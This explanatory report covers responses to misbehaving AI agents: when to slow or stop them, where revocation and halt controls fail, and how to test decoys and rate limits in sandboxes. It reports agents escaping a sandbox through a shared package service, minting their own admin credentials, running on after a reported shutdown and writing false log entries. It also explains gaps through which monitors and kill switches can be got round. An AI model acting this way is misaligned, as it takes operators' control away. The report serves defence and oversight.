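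*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) specifies how to report the state of agents. A monitoring program that suspects a threat marks the agent as "under-review" and gives a short reason. A coordinator compares this with other alerts, then either quarantines the agent or returns it to normal. Neither step needs a human decision. An operator could make the "under-review" mark trigger the slowdown, so that the agent is slowed while the coordinator decides.

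The operator should isolate an agent before revoking its keys, because an agent that loses its keys while it can still reach other systems may look for new ones. Isolation should also cut agents off from one another. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, responders disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages. The operator can also divert the agent to copies of the systems it uses instead of cutting it off.

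Revocation can fail even when the system reports success. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested a system in which eight gateways checked an agent's permissions. Two relay services each passed revocation orders to four of the gateways. The researchers blocked one relay from passing on an order it had already confirmed and stored, and 112 of 225 later calls still took effect. About half the calls succeeded because the blocked relay served half the gateways, so the result does not show how often revocation fails in practice. In a second test, an agent that could revise its plans made 145 changes after the supposed revocation, but none when every gateway enforced the order. Responders should therefore try the old key at each service instead of relying on a confirmation.

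They also have to replace any key that can create other credentials. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found a stored signing key that let them issue themselves new administrator credentials. Deleting the agents' accounts would not have been enough while that key still worked.

Revoking the keys before halting the process prevents a copy or script elsewhere from using them afterwards. But slow revocation shouldn't delay the halt.

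The halt should not depend on the agent's own software. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the pause, cancel and timeout controls of six widely used frameworks for running agents. In all six, some actions already under way could still take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Five of the frameworks can pause for human approval before an action, but if the agent requested two actions at once and only one needed approval, the other went ahead during the pause. Khan routed every action through a separate gate, which blocked all the failures he had measured, though it can't stop an action that bypasses it.

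An agent's work may continue even after a successful shutdown. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which the task is reported as cancelled, the process exits and its token stops working, but a message already waiting in a queue causes another machine to finish the job. In the paper's tests, such late actions went through in all three runs that only cancelled the task or withdrew the agent's authority. They failed when the service that would have carried them out also rejected work from the old task.

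Responders need to search for scheduled jobs, queued messages, new accounts, rented servers and other agents that the misbehaving agent started. Zhu and Wang allow three answers to whether the agent's work has stopped: yes, no and indeterminate. If a service can't be checked, the answer remains indeterminate however long responders wait. Reports of a complete shutdown can be wrong. OpenAI found one more version of its research models running six days after staff had reported them all shut down.

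The isolation should stay in place until the search is complete. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) similarly argues that, in much larger incidents, lifting containment before removing the threat forces responders to start over. It also suggests restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" first.

### When to slow and when to stop

Some systems match the response to the severity of the violation. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, which monitors agents on supercomputers. It throttles an agent's job for a minor violation, removes access to files for a moderate one and suspends the job for a severe one. For a critical violation, it ends the job and revokes its credentials. AEGIS detected the four kinds of attack tested, with a median delay of under a second.

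AEGIS compares each action with a list of permitted actions, so it is usually clear whether a violation has occurred. Many alerts are less certain, so the operator also has to consider how likely the agent is to be misbehaving.

Call that probability p. Suppose that slowing a well-behaved agent costs 1, in whatever unit the operator uses, and slowing a misbehaving one averts harm worth 30. Stopping a well-behaved agent costs 50, and stopping a misbehaving one averts 90. The expected values are

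slowing: 30p − 1(1 − p) = 31p − 1

stopping: 90p − 50(1 − p) = 140p − 50

Doing nothing has a value of zero in this comparison. Slowing has a value of 31p − 1, so it is better than doing nothing if p is above 1/31, or about 3 per cent. Stopping has a value of 140p − 50, so it is better than slowing if p is above 49/109, or about 45 per cent.

| Suspicion | Value of slowing | Value of stopping | Best choice |
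|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.4 | −47.2 | Do nothing |
| 10% | 2.1 | −36.0 | Slow |
| 40% | 11.4 | 6.0 | Slow |
| 70% | 20.7 | 48.0 | Stop |

The thresholds for slowing and stopping are far apart because a wrongful stop is 50 times as damaging as a wrongful slowdown, while a correct stop prevents only three times as much harm as a correct slowdown. If slowing were impossible, the operator should stop the agent at 36 per cent suspicion. Being able to slow the agent lets the operator act on much weaker evidence and wait for stronger evidence before stopping it.

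The thresholds depend on the agent's work and on the harm it could do. If the agent can do the harm in a single action, a general slowdown may avert only 2 instead of 30. Slowing the agent is then the best choice only between 33 and 36 per cent suspicion, and above that it is better to stop it. The operator should instead hold each request for such an action until someone approves it.

### How false alarms change the costs

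Most alerts about rare events are false, even with a good monitor. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 agents a day and one of them misbehaves. The monitor flags 90 per cent of misbehaving agents and 1 per cent of the others. It then raises an average of 0.9 correct alerts and about ten false ones a day, so about 8 per cent of alerts are correct. That is high enough to justify slowing a flagged agent but not stopping it. If the monitor flagged 5 per cent of well-behaved agents, only about 2 per cent of alerts would be correct, and even slowing would do more harm than good.

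Frequent false alarms also raise the thresholds. If 50 agents a day slow down for no reason, teams miss deadlines and begin to work around the limiter. If the harm from a wrongful slowdown rose from 1 to 5, the threshold for slowing would rise from 3 to 14 per cent. The benefit of slowing may also fall, because a slowdown averts little if responders ignore the alert. *Parallax* (2026), a proposal for separating an agent's reasoning from its actions, warns that people turn off safeguards that often block legitimate work, as they did with overly aggressive antivirus software.

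An operator might have a language model sort the alerts. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. The model removed 90 per cent of the false alarms it received, but it also dismissed between 31 and 44 per cent of the attacks. It dismissed more attacks when the attackers wrote innocent explanations into the logs, and an operator's own agent could do the same. Fixed rules that sent the highest-risk alerts straight to people made the model much safer to use. The same rules could prevent a model from lifting a slowdown on its own after a serious alert.

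A second check is a better use of the time the slowdown provides. Suppose the agent in the example has been slowed at 8 per cent suspicion, and a responder examines its recent actions. This examination flags 90 per cent of misbehaving agents and 5 per cent of well-behaved ones. If it flags this agent, suspicion rises to about 62 per cent and the responder should stop the agent. If it doesn't, suspicion falls to about 1 per cent and the slowdown can end. The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If they use the same log or look for the same signs, a second positive result adds much less evidence.

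### Cutting off access after an alert

Ghifiardi's *Optional Traps* experiments tested an automatic response that falls between slowing an agent and stopping it. A gateway in front of the records service blocked any client that used the fake key and lifted the block after 15 minutes. In the main study, the gateway blocked the agent in 19 of the 20 runs with the fake key.

The block did not protect the records any better than removing the leak alone, since no agent exported them in either case. With only 20 runs of each version, however, the true rate of successful exports could be as high as 16 per cent for both. But the block also ended the agent's access to the service, whereas an agent in the version without the fake key could keep trying. That could matter for a service with a second weakness, which this one did not have.

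In the one run where the gateway did not block the agent, the agent read the page with the fake key but tried a different, invalid key. The attempt failed without triggering a block, so the absence of a block doesn't show that an agent behaved well.

Ghifiardi also tested the link between alert and block on Google's cloud, using a script instead of an agent. The script gave the attacking client a valid key, so only an alert could cut it off. The client then logged in to a decoy run by OpenCanary, a free honeypot program. The first refusal came at most 303 milliseconds after the login began. A legitimate client using the same service then made 100 requests, and all succeeded.

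The gateway accepted only signed alerts less than 30 seconds old, and rejected forged and repeated ones. An automatic stop needs this kind of protection, because otherwise anyone who can fake an alert can shut down a company's agents.

The legitimate client in the cloud test was unaffected because it never touched a decoy. In the separate test with several agents, a legitimate agent used the fake key and lost its access. The gateway also identified some clients by network address, so it could have blocked innocent agents that shared an address with a misbehaving one. Giving every agent its own identity would be safer.

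A block that ends by itself after 15 minutes limits the harm from such mistakes, but it is risky if people take longer to respond. With the 65-minute response from the earlier example, a misbehaving agent would get its access back 50 minutes before the shutdown. The operator should restore access only after someone has reviewed the alert, or keep the agent slow until then.

### Automatic and human stops

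Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, measured how quickly software can handle an incident without a person. An AIR rule names a tool, a condition to check after each use of it, and a remedy. For example, after the agent runs code, the system might check whether a copy of a sensitive file is in an unprotected folder and, if so, delete the copy. AIR then ends the task and writes a new rule to prevent a repeat.

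| Agent | Check | Containment and recovery | Writing a new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 6.9 seconds | 10.5 seconds | 49.3 seconds |
| Simulated household robot | 8.6 seconds | 22.2 seconds | 94.0 seconds |
| Agent using a web browser | 11.7 seconds | 25.9 seconds | 36.3 seconds |

The check and the remedy together took between 17 and 38 seconds on average, a small fraction of the hour that OpenAI's targets allow. AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 4 per cent. The agents completed only 53 of those tasks, for reasons unrelated to AIR, so the test included less normal work than 85 completed tasks would have.

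These times would not apply directly to a misbehaving agent, because in AIR the agent itself checks for incidents and carries out the remedy. The agents in the study were following risky instructions and had no reason to hide the results, but an agent with an aim of its own could report that nothing was wrong. The operator should give both jobs to separate software, which could also run while the agent works. In the study, the checks made safe tasks take about 40 per cent longer.

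AIR also acts only after the harmful step. It can remove an exposed copy of a file, but it can't restore a deleted file or retrieve data that has already left the system.

People can take much longer than this. On 19 July, OpenAI's first stop came more than five hours after the alert. But software that acts without human approval will sometimes stop the wrong agent. Suppose an operator's records show that one kind of alert is correct seven times out of eight. That is well above the 45 per cent at which stopping becomes better than slowing in the example, so an automatic stop is reasonable for that kind of alert, though few alerts are likely to be this reliable.

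Gruetzemacher recommends different responses to accidents and to AI systems that resist control. Accidents call for circuit breakers, which act automatically and which people can reset quickly, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls. Resistance calls for escalation, in which people authorise each step and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. The proposal is for catastrophic incidents and is not backed by experiments. An operator seldom knows at the time of an alert which kind of incident it faces. It could treat the slowdown as a circuit breaker and the full stop as escalation, as long as nobody resets the breaker just because the agent has gone quiet.

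Current products mostly leave the decision to people:

- Okta, which manages logins for companies, offers a manual kill switch for AI agents. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, its linked application and the server that authorises it. After that, the agent can't get new tokens (digital passes that prove its identity), but its existing ones work until they expire unless someone revokes them. If they last an hour, an administrator who forgets this step leaves the agent with up to an hour of access.
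- MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, flags suspicious agents automatically, but a person must review the case before quarantining one. According to MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the quarantine blocks the agent's access to its model, and an administrator can undo it in seconds. It works only on connections where the company has installed the blocking policy. A script that the agent has already started could also continue, since it doesn't need the model. By default, the system waits an hour before repeating an alert about the same problem, so a missed alert could cost an hour.

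Mistaken stops do less harm when they are narrower. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that MuleSoft's customers can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026) announced that administrators can now revoke one type of credential, such as personal access tokens, without revoking all of a user's credentials. If a narrower stop reduced the harm from a mistake from 50 to 20 and averted just as much harm from misbehaviour, stopping would be better than slowing once suspicion reached 24 per cent, instead of 45 per cent. But a stop averts much less harm if the agent still has another working credential.

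### A deadline for the stop

Slowing an agent can make it easier to put off stopping it. The agent does less damage per hour and sets off fewer alerts, so watching for another ten minutes always seems to do little harm. Responders may also be learning something useful, such as how the agent got its access or where its copies are. But they can keep watching without ever deciding whether to stop the agent, as OpenAI's staff did in effect when they let the evaluation run after the alert of 27 June.

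People sometimes fail to act even when they have the means and the authority. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a February 2026 accident at a Massachusetts station in which a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator. For more than twenty minutes, passengers went by without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone was allowed to use. An employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

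Perez also had two language models classify reports of harm from AI. In about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, the technical means were mostly missing in incidents involving AI agents, while the authority to stop the system was mostly missing in cases of economic and social harm. A deadline therefore helps only an operator that has already built and tested a way to stop its agents.

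At the deadline, the system should automatically start shutting the agent down unless someone has cleared it. The operator can calculate the deadline from the fastest harmful run seen in tests. In the earlier example, cutting the agent to a sixth of its speed delayed the harm until 84 minutes after the alert. If revoking the keys and halting the process takes five minutes, the shutdown has to begin within 79 minutes of the alert. A 60-minute deadline would leave a 19-minute margin for a faster attack or a slow revocation.

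An automatic stop may be justified even when the alert falls short of the usual threshold. If nobody investigates an alert that has an 8 per cent chance of being correct, the chance is still 8 per cent an hour later, far below the 45 per cent needed for a stop. But the slowdown is worth less as the deadline approaches, because a misbehaving agent is by then close to doing the harm. The automatic stop can also be milder than the one in the example, suspending the process and blocking its keys while preserving its record and unfinished work.

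Suppose a wrongful suspension does 7 units of harm and a correct one prevents 90. When the alert arrives, slowing the agent is slightly better than suspending it at 8 per cent suspicion, with a value of 1.6 compared with 1.0. By the deadline, slowing has no further benefit, and suspending the agent is better than letting it continue if suspicion is above 7/97, or about 7 per cent. The operator should therefore suspend the agent if nobody has answered the alert by then, and end the process permanently only after someone has reviewed the evidence.

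A few details determine whether the deadline works:

- The clock starts when the monitor raises the alert. If it started when someone opened the alert, an unanswered page would never lead to a stop.
- Only a named person can extend the deadline, and only once, by writing down what they expect to learn and by when. If the answer does not come, the stop goes ahead.
- The timer runs where the agent can't change it. Gruetzemacher argues that if a circuit breaker itself fails, the system should disconnect.

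Short-lived credentials are a simple way to meet the last condition. During a slowdown, the operator could replace the agent's keys with ones that expire after ten minutes, and have the timer renew them until the deadline. If the timer crashes or loses its connection, the keys expire within ten minutes. As Zhu and Wang point out, expiry does not cancel work that a service has already accepted, so the operator still needs the check for surviving jobs.

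OpenAI is developing software to end evaluations when paged staff don't respond, and it eventually aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It is also making clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Approving a restart needs as much care as stopping a run. When OpenAI resumed its evaluations on 7 July, the agents were back on the internet within a day. Before a restart, the responders should have to explain what caused the alert and what they have changed. Someone outside the project should approve the restart, because the project's own staff have the most to gain from getting the agent back to work.

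## Testing delay tactics in a sandbox

An operator has to know how soon a slowed agent could do serious harm before it can set a deadline for stopping the agent. The operator can measure this in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where an agent can act without reaching real systems.

### A test plan

1. State the delay required.
2. Build an environment like the one the agent works in.
3. Check the isolation, the scoring and the emergency stop with harmless programs.
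4. Run the agent without any delay tactic.
5. Add one tactic at a time.
6. Combine the tactics that worked.
7. Repeat the tests with a decoy-aware agent, one that has been warned to expect decoys.
8. Repeat them with several cooperating agents.
9. Give ordinary work to well-behaved agents while the tactics are in place.

Suppose an operator needs 65 minutes to stop an agent that tidies cloud accounts. It might require that no more than 5 per cent of test runs do serious harm within 65 minutes of the alert. A well-behaved agent will rarely do the harm unprompted, so the team gives it a harmful order, such as to copy every access key it finds to a collection point inside the sandbox. For each run, the team records when the agent took its first harmful step, when the alert arrived and when the harm was complete.

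The team should write down the pass mark before the first run, so that nobody can later pick whichever measure looks best. Ghifiardi did this for his 60-run study of fake keys. One of his conditions was that the agent succeed in at least 80 per cent of the runs with no defence. Without such a condition, an incompetent agent can make any defence look effective.

Baseline runs should use the same model, instructions and time limit as runs with a tactic. The team should also alternate baseline and tactic runs, because a model provider may respond more slowly at busy times, which could be mistaken for an effect of the tactic. Ghifiardi rotated the order of his three versions and gave every run a fresh target and a new conversation. Roh and colleagues, who diverted attackers to an isolated copy of an application, gave them 1,500 seconds with the defence and 1,200 without it. The extra time partly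 made up for the defence's slow answers but made the runs harder to compare.

Testing every combination is rarely practical, because even nine techniques can be combined in 2^9 = 512 ways. The decoy vendor Tracebit tested 11 of these in October: none, each technique alone, and all nine together. A team that finds a successful combination can remove one technique at a time to see which ones are unnecessary.

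The decoy-aware agent needs its own baseline, in which it gets the same warning about decoys but faces none. The warning alone may make an agent more cautious, so if the baseline agent isn't warned, the effect of the warning could be mistaken for the effect of the tactic. Roh and colleagues avoided this problem by telling the attackers in every condition to distrust convenient shortcuts.

Tests on groups of agents also need a baseline with the same number of agents on the same hardware. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, six agents shared a single model server and averaged about five turns each in three minutes. They stole nothing, but only because they ran out of time. In another trial, a safety guard in the test software blocked 19 of one agent's 40 calls. Each group counts as one run because its members affect one another.

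In the last step, the team compares how many ordinary tasks the agents finish with and without the tactics, how long they take and how often they set off a false alarm. The tasks should include awkward ones, such as using an application with broken links. Roh and colleagues used a link-following program as an innocent visitor, and it came under suspicion in two of 117 runs, both on an application of this kind. For a rate limit, the team can also replay logs of past work and count the tasks the limit would have slowed, which takes less computation than running them again.

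### Tracebit's test range

Tracebit described its own test range in November 2026. Each environment imitates a company's Amazon cloud, and the most complex one represents a pharmaceutical company. The roles, documents, backups and code are consistent with one another, and several routes lead from limited access to sensitive data. Tracebit can run 120 of these environments at once. It says simpler set-ups, such as a local machine or a single bare cloud account, gave it bad data.

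Even this elaborate range had three faults, and each could distort a measurement of delay:

- Agents spotted that the cloud was an imitation. An agent that knows it is in a test may behave differently from one that believes the systems are real.
- Agents found footholds left by earlier runs. They could then start partway through the attack, so a tactic would seem to delay them less than it did.
- Agents completed attacks that the scoring code did not recognise. Each of these would count as a success for the defence.

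Tracebit now starts every test from a blank environment. Roh and colleagues used checks that would catch the second and third faults. They accepted a new task only if the scorer reported no success at the start and success after a known attack, and if removing the task left nothing behind. They also found that a missing software module had silently dropped their decoy pages from one experiment, and kept only the runs made after they fixed it. A team should therefore confirm at the start of each run that the tactic is working.

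An agent can also get credit it hasn't earned. NIST evaluators who reviewed transcripts of cybersecurity tests found that agents had looked up published solutions online. In a test of delay, such lookups would make the baseline unrealistically fast. Roh and colleagues scanned each ARTEX run for five signs of cheating and discarded seven decoy runs in which the agent had used a web tool. Someone on the team should also read a sample of transcripts from every condition, including runs the scorer marked as failures.

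An engineer can also give a prototype to an agent on Tracebit's range, which installs it, runs the experiment and reports within minutes whether the attacker's score changed. If the team tests many prototypes this way, some useless ones will look good by chance. Suppose an attacker succeeds in half of its runs, whatever the defence. The chance of two or fewer successes in ten runs is about 5 per cent, but if the team tests 20 useless prototypes, the chance that at least one produces such a result is about 68 per cent. The team should test the most promising prototype again and judge it only on the new runs.

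An operator testing its own agent should copy the systems the agent normally uses, but with fake data and credentials. It should also provide the usual tools, instructions and notes, so that the agent being tested has the same information about those systems as the deployed one.

### Perry's early trial with an AI agent

*Perry*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University, describes software for testing decoys on emulated networks. The user specifies the attacker, the defence and the network separately, so the same attacker and defence can run on any network. With Perry, one decoy defence took 44 lines of code instead of 467, and the researchers used the software to test 55 combinations.

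In one emulated network, a mixture of decoy machines, fake credentials and fake data delayed a scripted attacker by 49 per cent. The same defence delayed another scripted attacker, which already knew the network, by about 2.5 per cent. The second attacker went straight for the real data and touched the decoys afterwards. An operator that tests decoys on an agent new to its systems could therefore greatly overestimate how long they would delay its own agent, which may already know those systems.

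The researchers also tried an AI agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ten times with each defence.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent stole data | Share of commands spent on decoys |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 | 0% |
| Static decoys | 0 of 10 | 92% |
| Decoy machines with fake credentials and data | 0 of 10 | 90% |
| Decoys that trigger the restoration of affected machines | 0 of 10 | 88% |

Decoys clearly took up most of the agent's commands, but the trial is weak evidence that they prevented theft. Compare the first two rows. If the decoys made no difference, the two thefts could have fallen on any two of the 20 runs, and there are 190 such pairs. In 45 of them both thefts fall among the runs without decoys, and in another 45 both fall among the runs with decoys. A result this lopsided would therefore occur by chance with probability

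(45 + 45) / 190 ≈ 0.47

This calculation is Fisher's exact test, and researchers usually want a probability below 0.05. Pooling the three decoy defences gives no thefts in 30 runs and a probability of about 0.06, which is suggestive but still above that threshold.

The main problem is that the agent stole data in only two of ten runs without decoys, which left little for the decoys to prevent. If it had stolen data in five of those runs and in none of the ten with decoys, the p-value would have been about 0.03. With the original rates but 30 runs in each condition, there would have been six thefts without decoys and none with them, giving a p-value of about 0.02.

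Testing the same tasks with and without a defence makes it easier to see an effect. In each of Roh and colleagues' two comparisons using the attack framework ARTEX, 15 tasks had different outcomes. In all 15, ARTEX broke into the real application only when the application was undefended. If the defence had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to go either way, so the chance of all 15 going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)^15, or about one in 16,000.

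### What a run of zeros can show

A team that sees no harm in any of its runs still needs to know how high the true rate could be. If the agent does harm with probability q in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − q)^n. The highest q for which this chance is at least 5 per cent is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Statisticians call this a one-sided 95 per cent upper bound.

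| Independent runs with no harm | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Some researchers, including Roh and colleagues, report a two-sided interval instead. Its upper end is a little higher, about 31 per cent after ten runs.

Ten runs are enough to discard a tactic that obviously fails, but the operator in the example needs about 60 to support its 5 per cent limit. At the average model costs that Tracebit reported for GPT-6 Astra in October, 60 baseline runs and 60 with all nine techniques would cost about $1,640 in total, excluding the cloud environment. An operator could run this many tests for its final design, if not for every prototype.

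The same bounds apply to the fastest run and to false alarms. If an operator sets its shutdown deadline by the fastest of ten harmful runs, up to 26 per cent of future runs could be faster still. With 60 runs, the figure falls to 5 per cent. An operator that sees no false alarms in 60 ordinary tasks could still have a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, or 50 a day for 1,000 agents doing one task a day each. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent takes about 300 tasks without a false alarm.

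All of this assumes that the runs are independent, and several runs on one application usually aren't. If a decoy suits an application, it will probably hold the agent on the second and third attempts too. The AgentSnare test, in which a growing fake system held off every attack, had four models make three attempts on each of 15 applications. The strength of that result depends on whether attempts on the same application count as separate tests.

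| Unit of evidence | Number with no successful attack | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Each run | 180 | 1.7% |
| Each pair of model and application | 60 | 5% |
| Each pair that was exploitable without a defence | 29 | 10% |
| Each application | 15 | 18% |

The last row is the safest guide to how the defence would do on a new application. Wang and colleagues similarly used 15 averages, one for each application, to calculate the uncertainty in the share of calls that went to the decoy.

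A standard formula covers the cases in between. With m runs on each application and a correlation of ρ between runs on the same one, N runs are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. Sixty runs spread over 20 applications, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth 60 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 30, and the upper bound rises from 5 to about 10 per cent.

An operator protecting a single environment can run all 60 tests in copies of it. The result applies to that environment and the orders used in the test. A new tool or a different kind of task requires new tests.

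### Measuring the delay

A tactic can slow an agent without stopping it, so the team also has to compare how long runs take to do harm. The average time of the runs that do harm is a poor measure, because it leaves out the slowest runs, which reach the time limit first. Suppose ten baseline runs do harm after 10, 10, 20, 20, 30, 30, 90, 90, 100 and 100 minutes, and a tactic doubles each of these times. If the test stops every run after 120 minutes, the slowest four runs with the tactic never finish. The other six average 40 minutes, compared with 50 minutes for the baseline, so the tactic appears to speed the agent up.

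| Measure | Without the tactic | With the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Average time of successful runs | 50 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Average, counting unfinished runs as 120 minutes | 50 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Runs that did harm within 25 minutes | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Runs that did harm within 65 minutes | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

By the first measure, the tactic seems to have made the agent faster. The second measure includes every run but still understates the delay, because the true average with the tactic is 100 minutes. The last two rows are the most useful to an operator. Doubling the agent's times halves the number of failures for a team that responds in 25 minutes but doesn't reduce it for a team that takes 65.

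A survival curve gives this information for every possible response time. It plots the share of runs in which the agent has not yet done the harm, and unfinished runs stay in that share until the time limit. The area under the curve is the second average in the table, which statisticians call the restricted mean survival time. The Perry researchers similarly gave failed attackers the maximum time for the network.

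Some runs end early for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent, such as a fault in the cloud service. The Kaplan–Meier method uses these runs for as long as they lasted. Each time an agent does harm, the method multiplies the curve by

1 − d / n

where n is the number of runs still in progress just before that moment and d is the number in which the agent then does the harm. Suppose one of ten runs does harm at 10 minutes, a cloud fault ends another at 15, and one of the remaining eight does harm at 20. The curve falls first to 9/10, and then to 9/10 × 7/8, or about 79 per cent.

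Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied this method to 84,540 runs of a game unrelated to security. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward and end the game, or wait for a larger one. More than four in five agents waited to the end, so averaging only those that took the small reward would have left out most of the data. The restricted mean was 16.5 steps.

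A team testing delay tactics has to record a run in which the agent gives up differently from one interrupted by a cloud fault. Suppose five of ten agents give up after 10 minutes and the other five do harm after an hour. If the team recorded the first five runs as interrupted, the curve showing the share of runs without harm would fall to zero at one hour, as though every agent had succeeded. The team should instead count those five as harmless until the time limit. A run in which the model refuses the test's orders at the start doesn't test the tactic, so the team should replace it and report how many runs it replaced for this reason.

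The operator can then pair each of the agent's times with each of its own response times. With 60 agent times from test runs, measured from the alert, and 20 response times from drills, there are 1,200 pairs. The share of pairs in which the response took longer than the agent is an estimate of how often the operator would be too late. The estimate will reflect the occasional very slow response if some drills take place at night and without warning.

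### Keeping the test contained

OpenAI's July 2026 incident began in an evaluation environment meant to isolate agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee agents will stay inside their test environments. Testing delay tactics carries an extra risk, because deliberately obstructing a persistent agent may drive it to riskier methods.

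First, a run must not share any service with other runs or with the operator's real systems. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, but many could reach the same software-package service using the same credentials. This gave the agents a way to communicate and, eventually, a way to get out of the sandboxes. OpenAI has since removed that service from the environment. A test team can install the packages it needs before the run starts, or give each run its own copy of the service and delete it afterwards. Agents meant to cooperate should have a channel that serves only their group.

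Software outside the sandbox has to enforce the limits on network access, spending and time, and the agent should have no account on the machines that run that software. OpenAI now plans two separate layers of network isolation for its riskiest work, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure, so that a single failure does not give the agent a way out.

Roh and colleagues checked the sandbox's isolation before each set of ARTEX runs. They confirmed that the agent could reach the test application but not outside machines, that it could reach its model only through the approved route, and that the system logged blocked attempts. They repeated the check after adding a new component.

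The test equipment needs checking too. Ghifiardi found that his monitoring hub could have passed requests to other internal machines, and that its settings did not reliably block outgoing traffic.

The team should also keep logs outside the sandbox, because an agent that can alter them can spoil the measurement. Greenblatt and his co-investigators found false entries, all on a small scale, in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated from the incident. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, so the two accounts may concern different records. The team should use the times recorded by the services that carried out the agent's actions.

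Finally, the team has to test the emergency stop before needing it. The team can start a group of harmless agents, have them launch a long script and schedule a later job, and then trigger the stop. The test passes only if every process ends, the scheduled job never runs and the old credentials no longer work. The stop should also trigger automatically at the time limit.

The team also needs a rule that any contact with a system outside the sandbox ends all the runs immediately, before anyone debates whether the contact did harm.

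### What a sandbox cannot show

A test agent ordered to attack starts looking for weaknesses immediately and has no reason to hide this from whoever gave the order. An agent that turns against its operator unprompted may do so weeks into a job, using access it already has, and may take one harmful step among hundreds of useful ones. It might touch fewer decoys than the test agent, or stop as soon as it notices it is being slowed down. A survival curve measured on the test agent could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well delay tactics would work on an agent that turns unprompted.

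The agent's instructions and software also affect its behaviour, as OpenAI found after the incident. An operator should therefore test the version of the agent it actually uses, and retest when the model changes.

A sandbox contains only the routes to harm that someone built into it, deliberately or by accident. The Perry paper acknowledges that its framework can't evaluate defences against attackers nobody has foreseen. OpenAI's agents got out through flaws nobody knew about until the agents found them, and a test without those flaws would not have measured how quickly they could escape that way.

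Models deliberately trained to misbehave could be a partial remedy. Intelligibberish's *56 AI Models Trained to Lie* (2026) describes AuditBench, a set of 56 models in which researchers planted hidden behaviours to test AI agents that investigate other models. The agents often failed to reach the right conclusion even when their tools had found accurate evidence.

To test delay tactics, a team could train a copy of the model behind its agent to collect access keys during routine maintenance and hide that it is doing so. The team would then give this copy ordinary work, without mentioning an attack, and measure how long each tactic delayed it from collecting keys. The team could also train copies with different motives. Højmark and colleagues' experiment on o3 suggests one way to produce an agent that seeks reward, which is to change what the model believes its grader wants.

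Models trained to misbehave have drawbacks. Intelligibberish calls AuditBench a best case for detection, because the researchers had designed the behaviours and knew what to look for. A trained habit of collecting keys may also be cruder and easier to interrupt than misbehaviour that arises by itself. Many operators rent their models and can't train them this way. Those that can should keep the misbehaving model inside the sandbox and delete it after the tests.

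If a tactic fails to delay a model trained to misbehave, the operator has good reason not to rely on it. Success is less conclusive, especially for a decoy, because how long a decoy occupies the model depends on the motives the team chose to train. A rate limit is easier to verify because the team can count the actions that reach a service and confirm that the limit holds, whatever the agent is trying to do.
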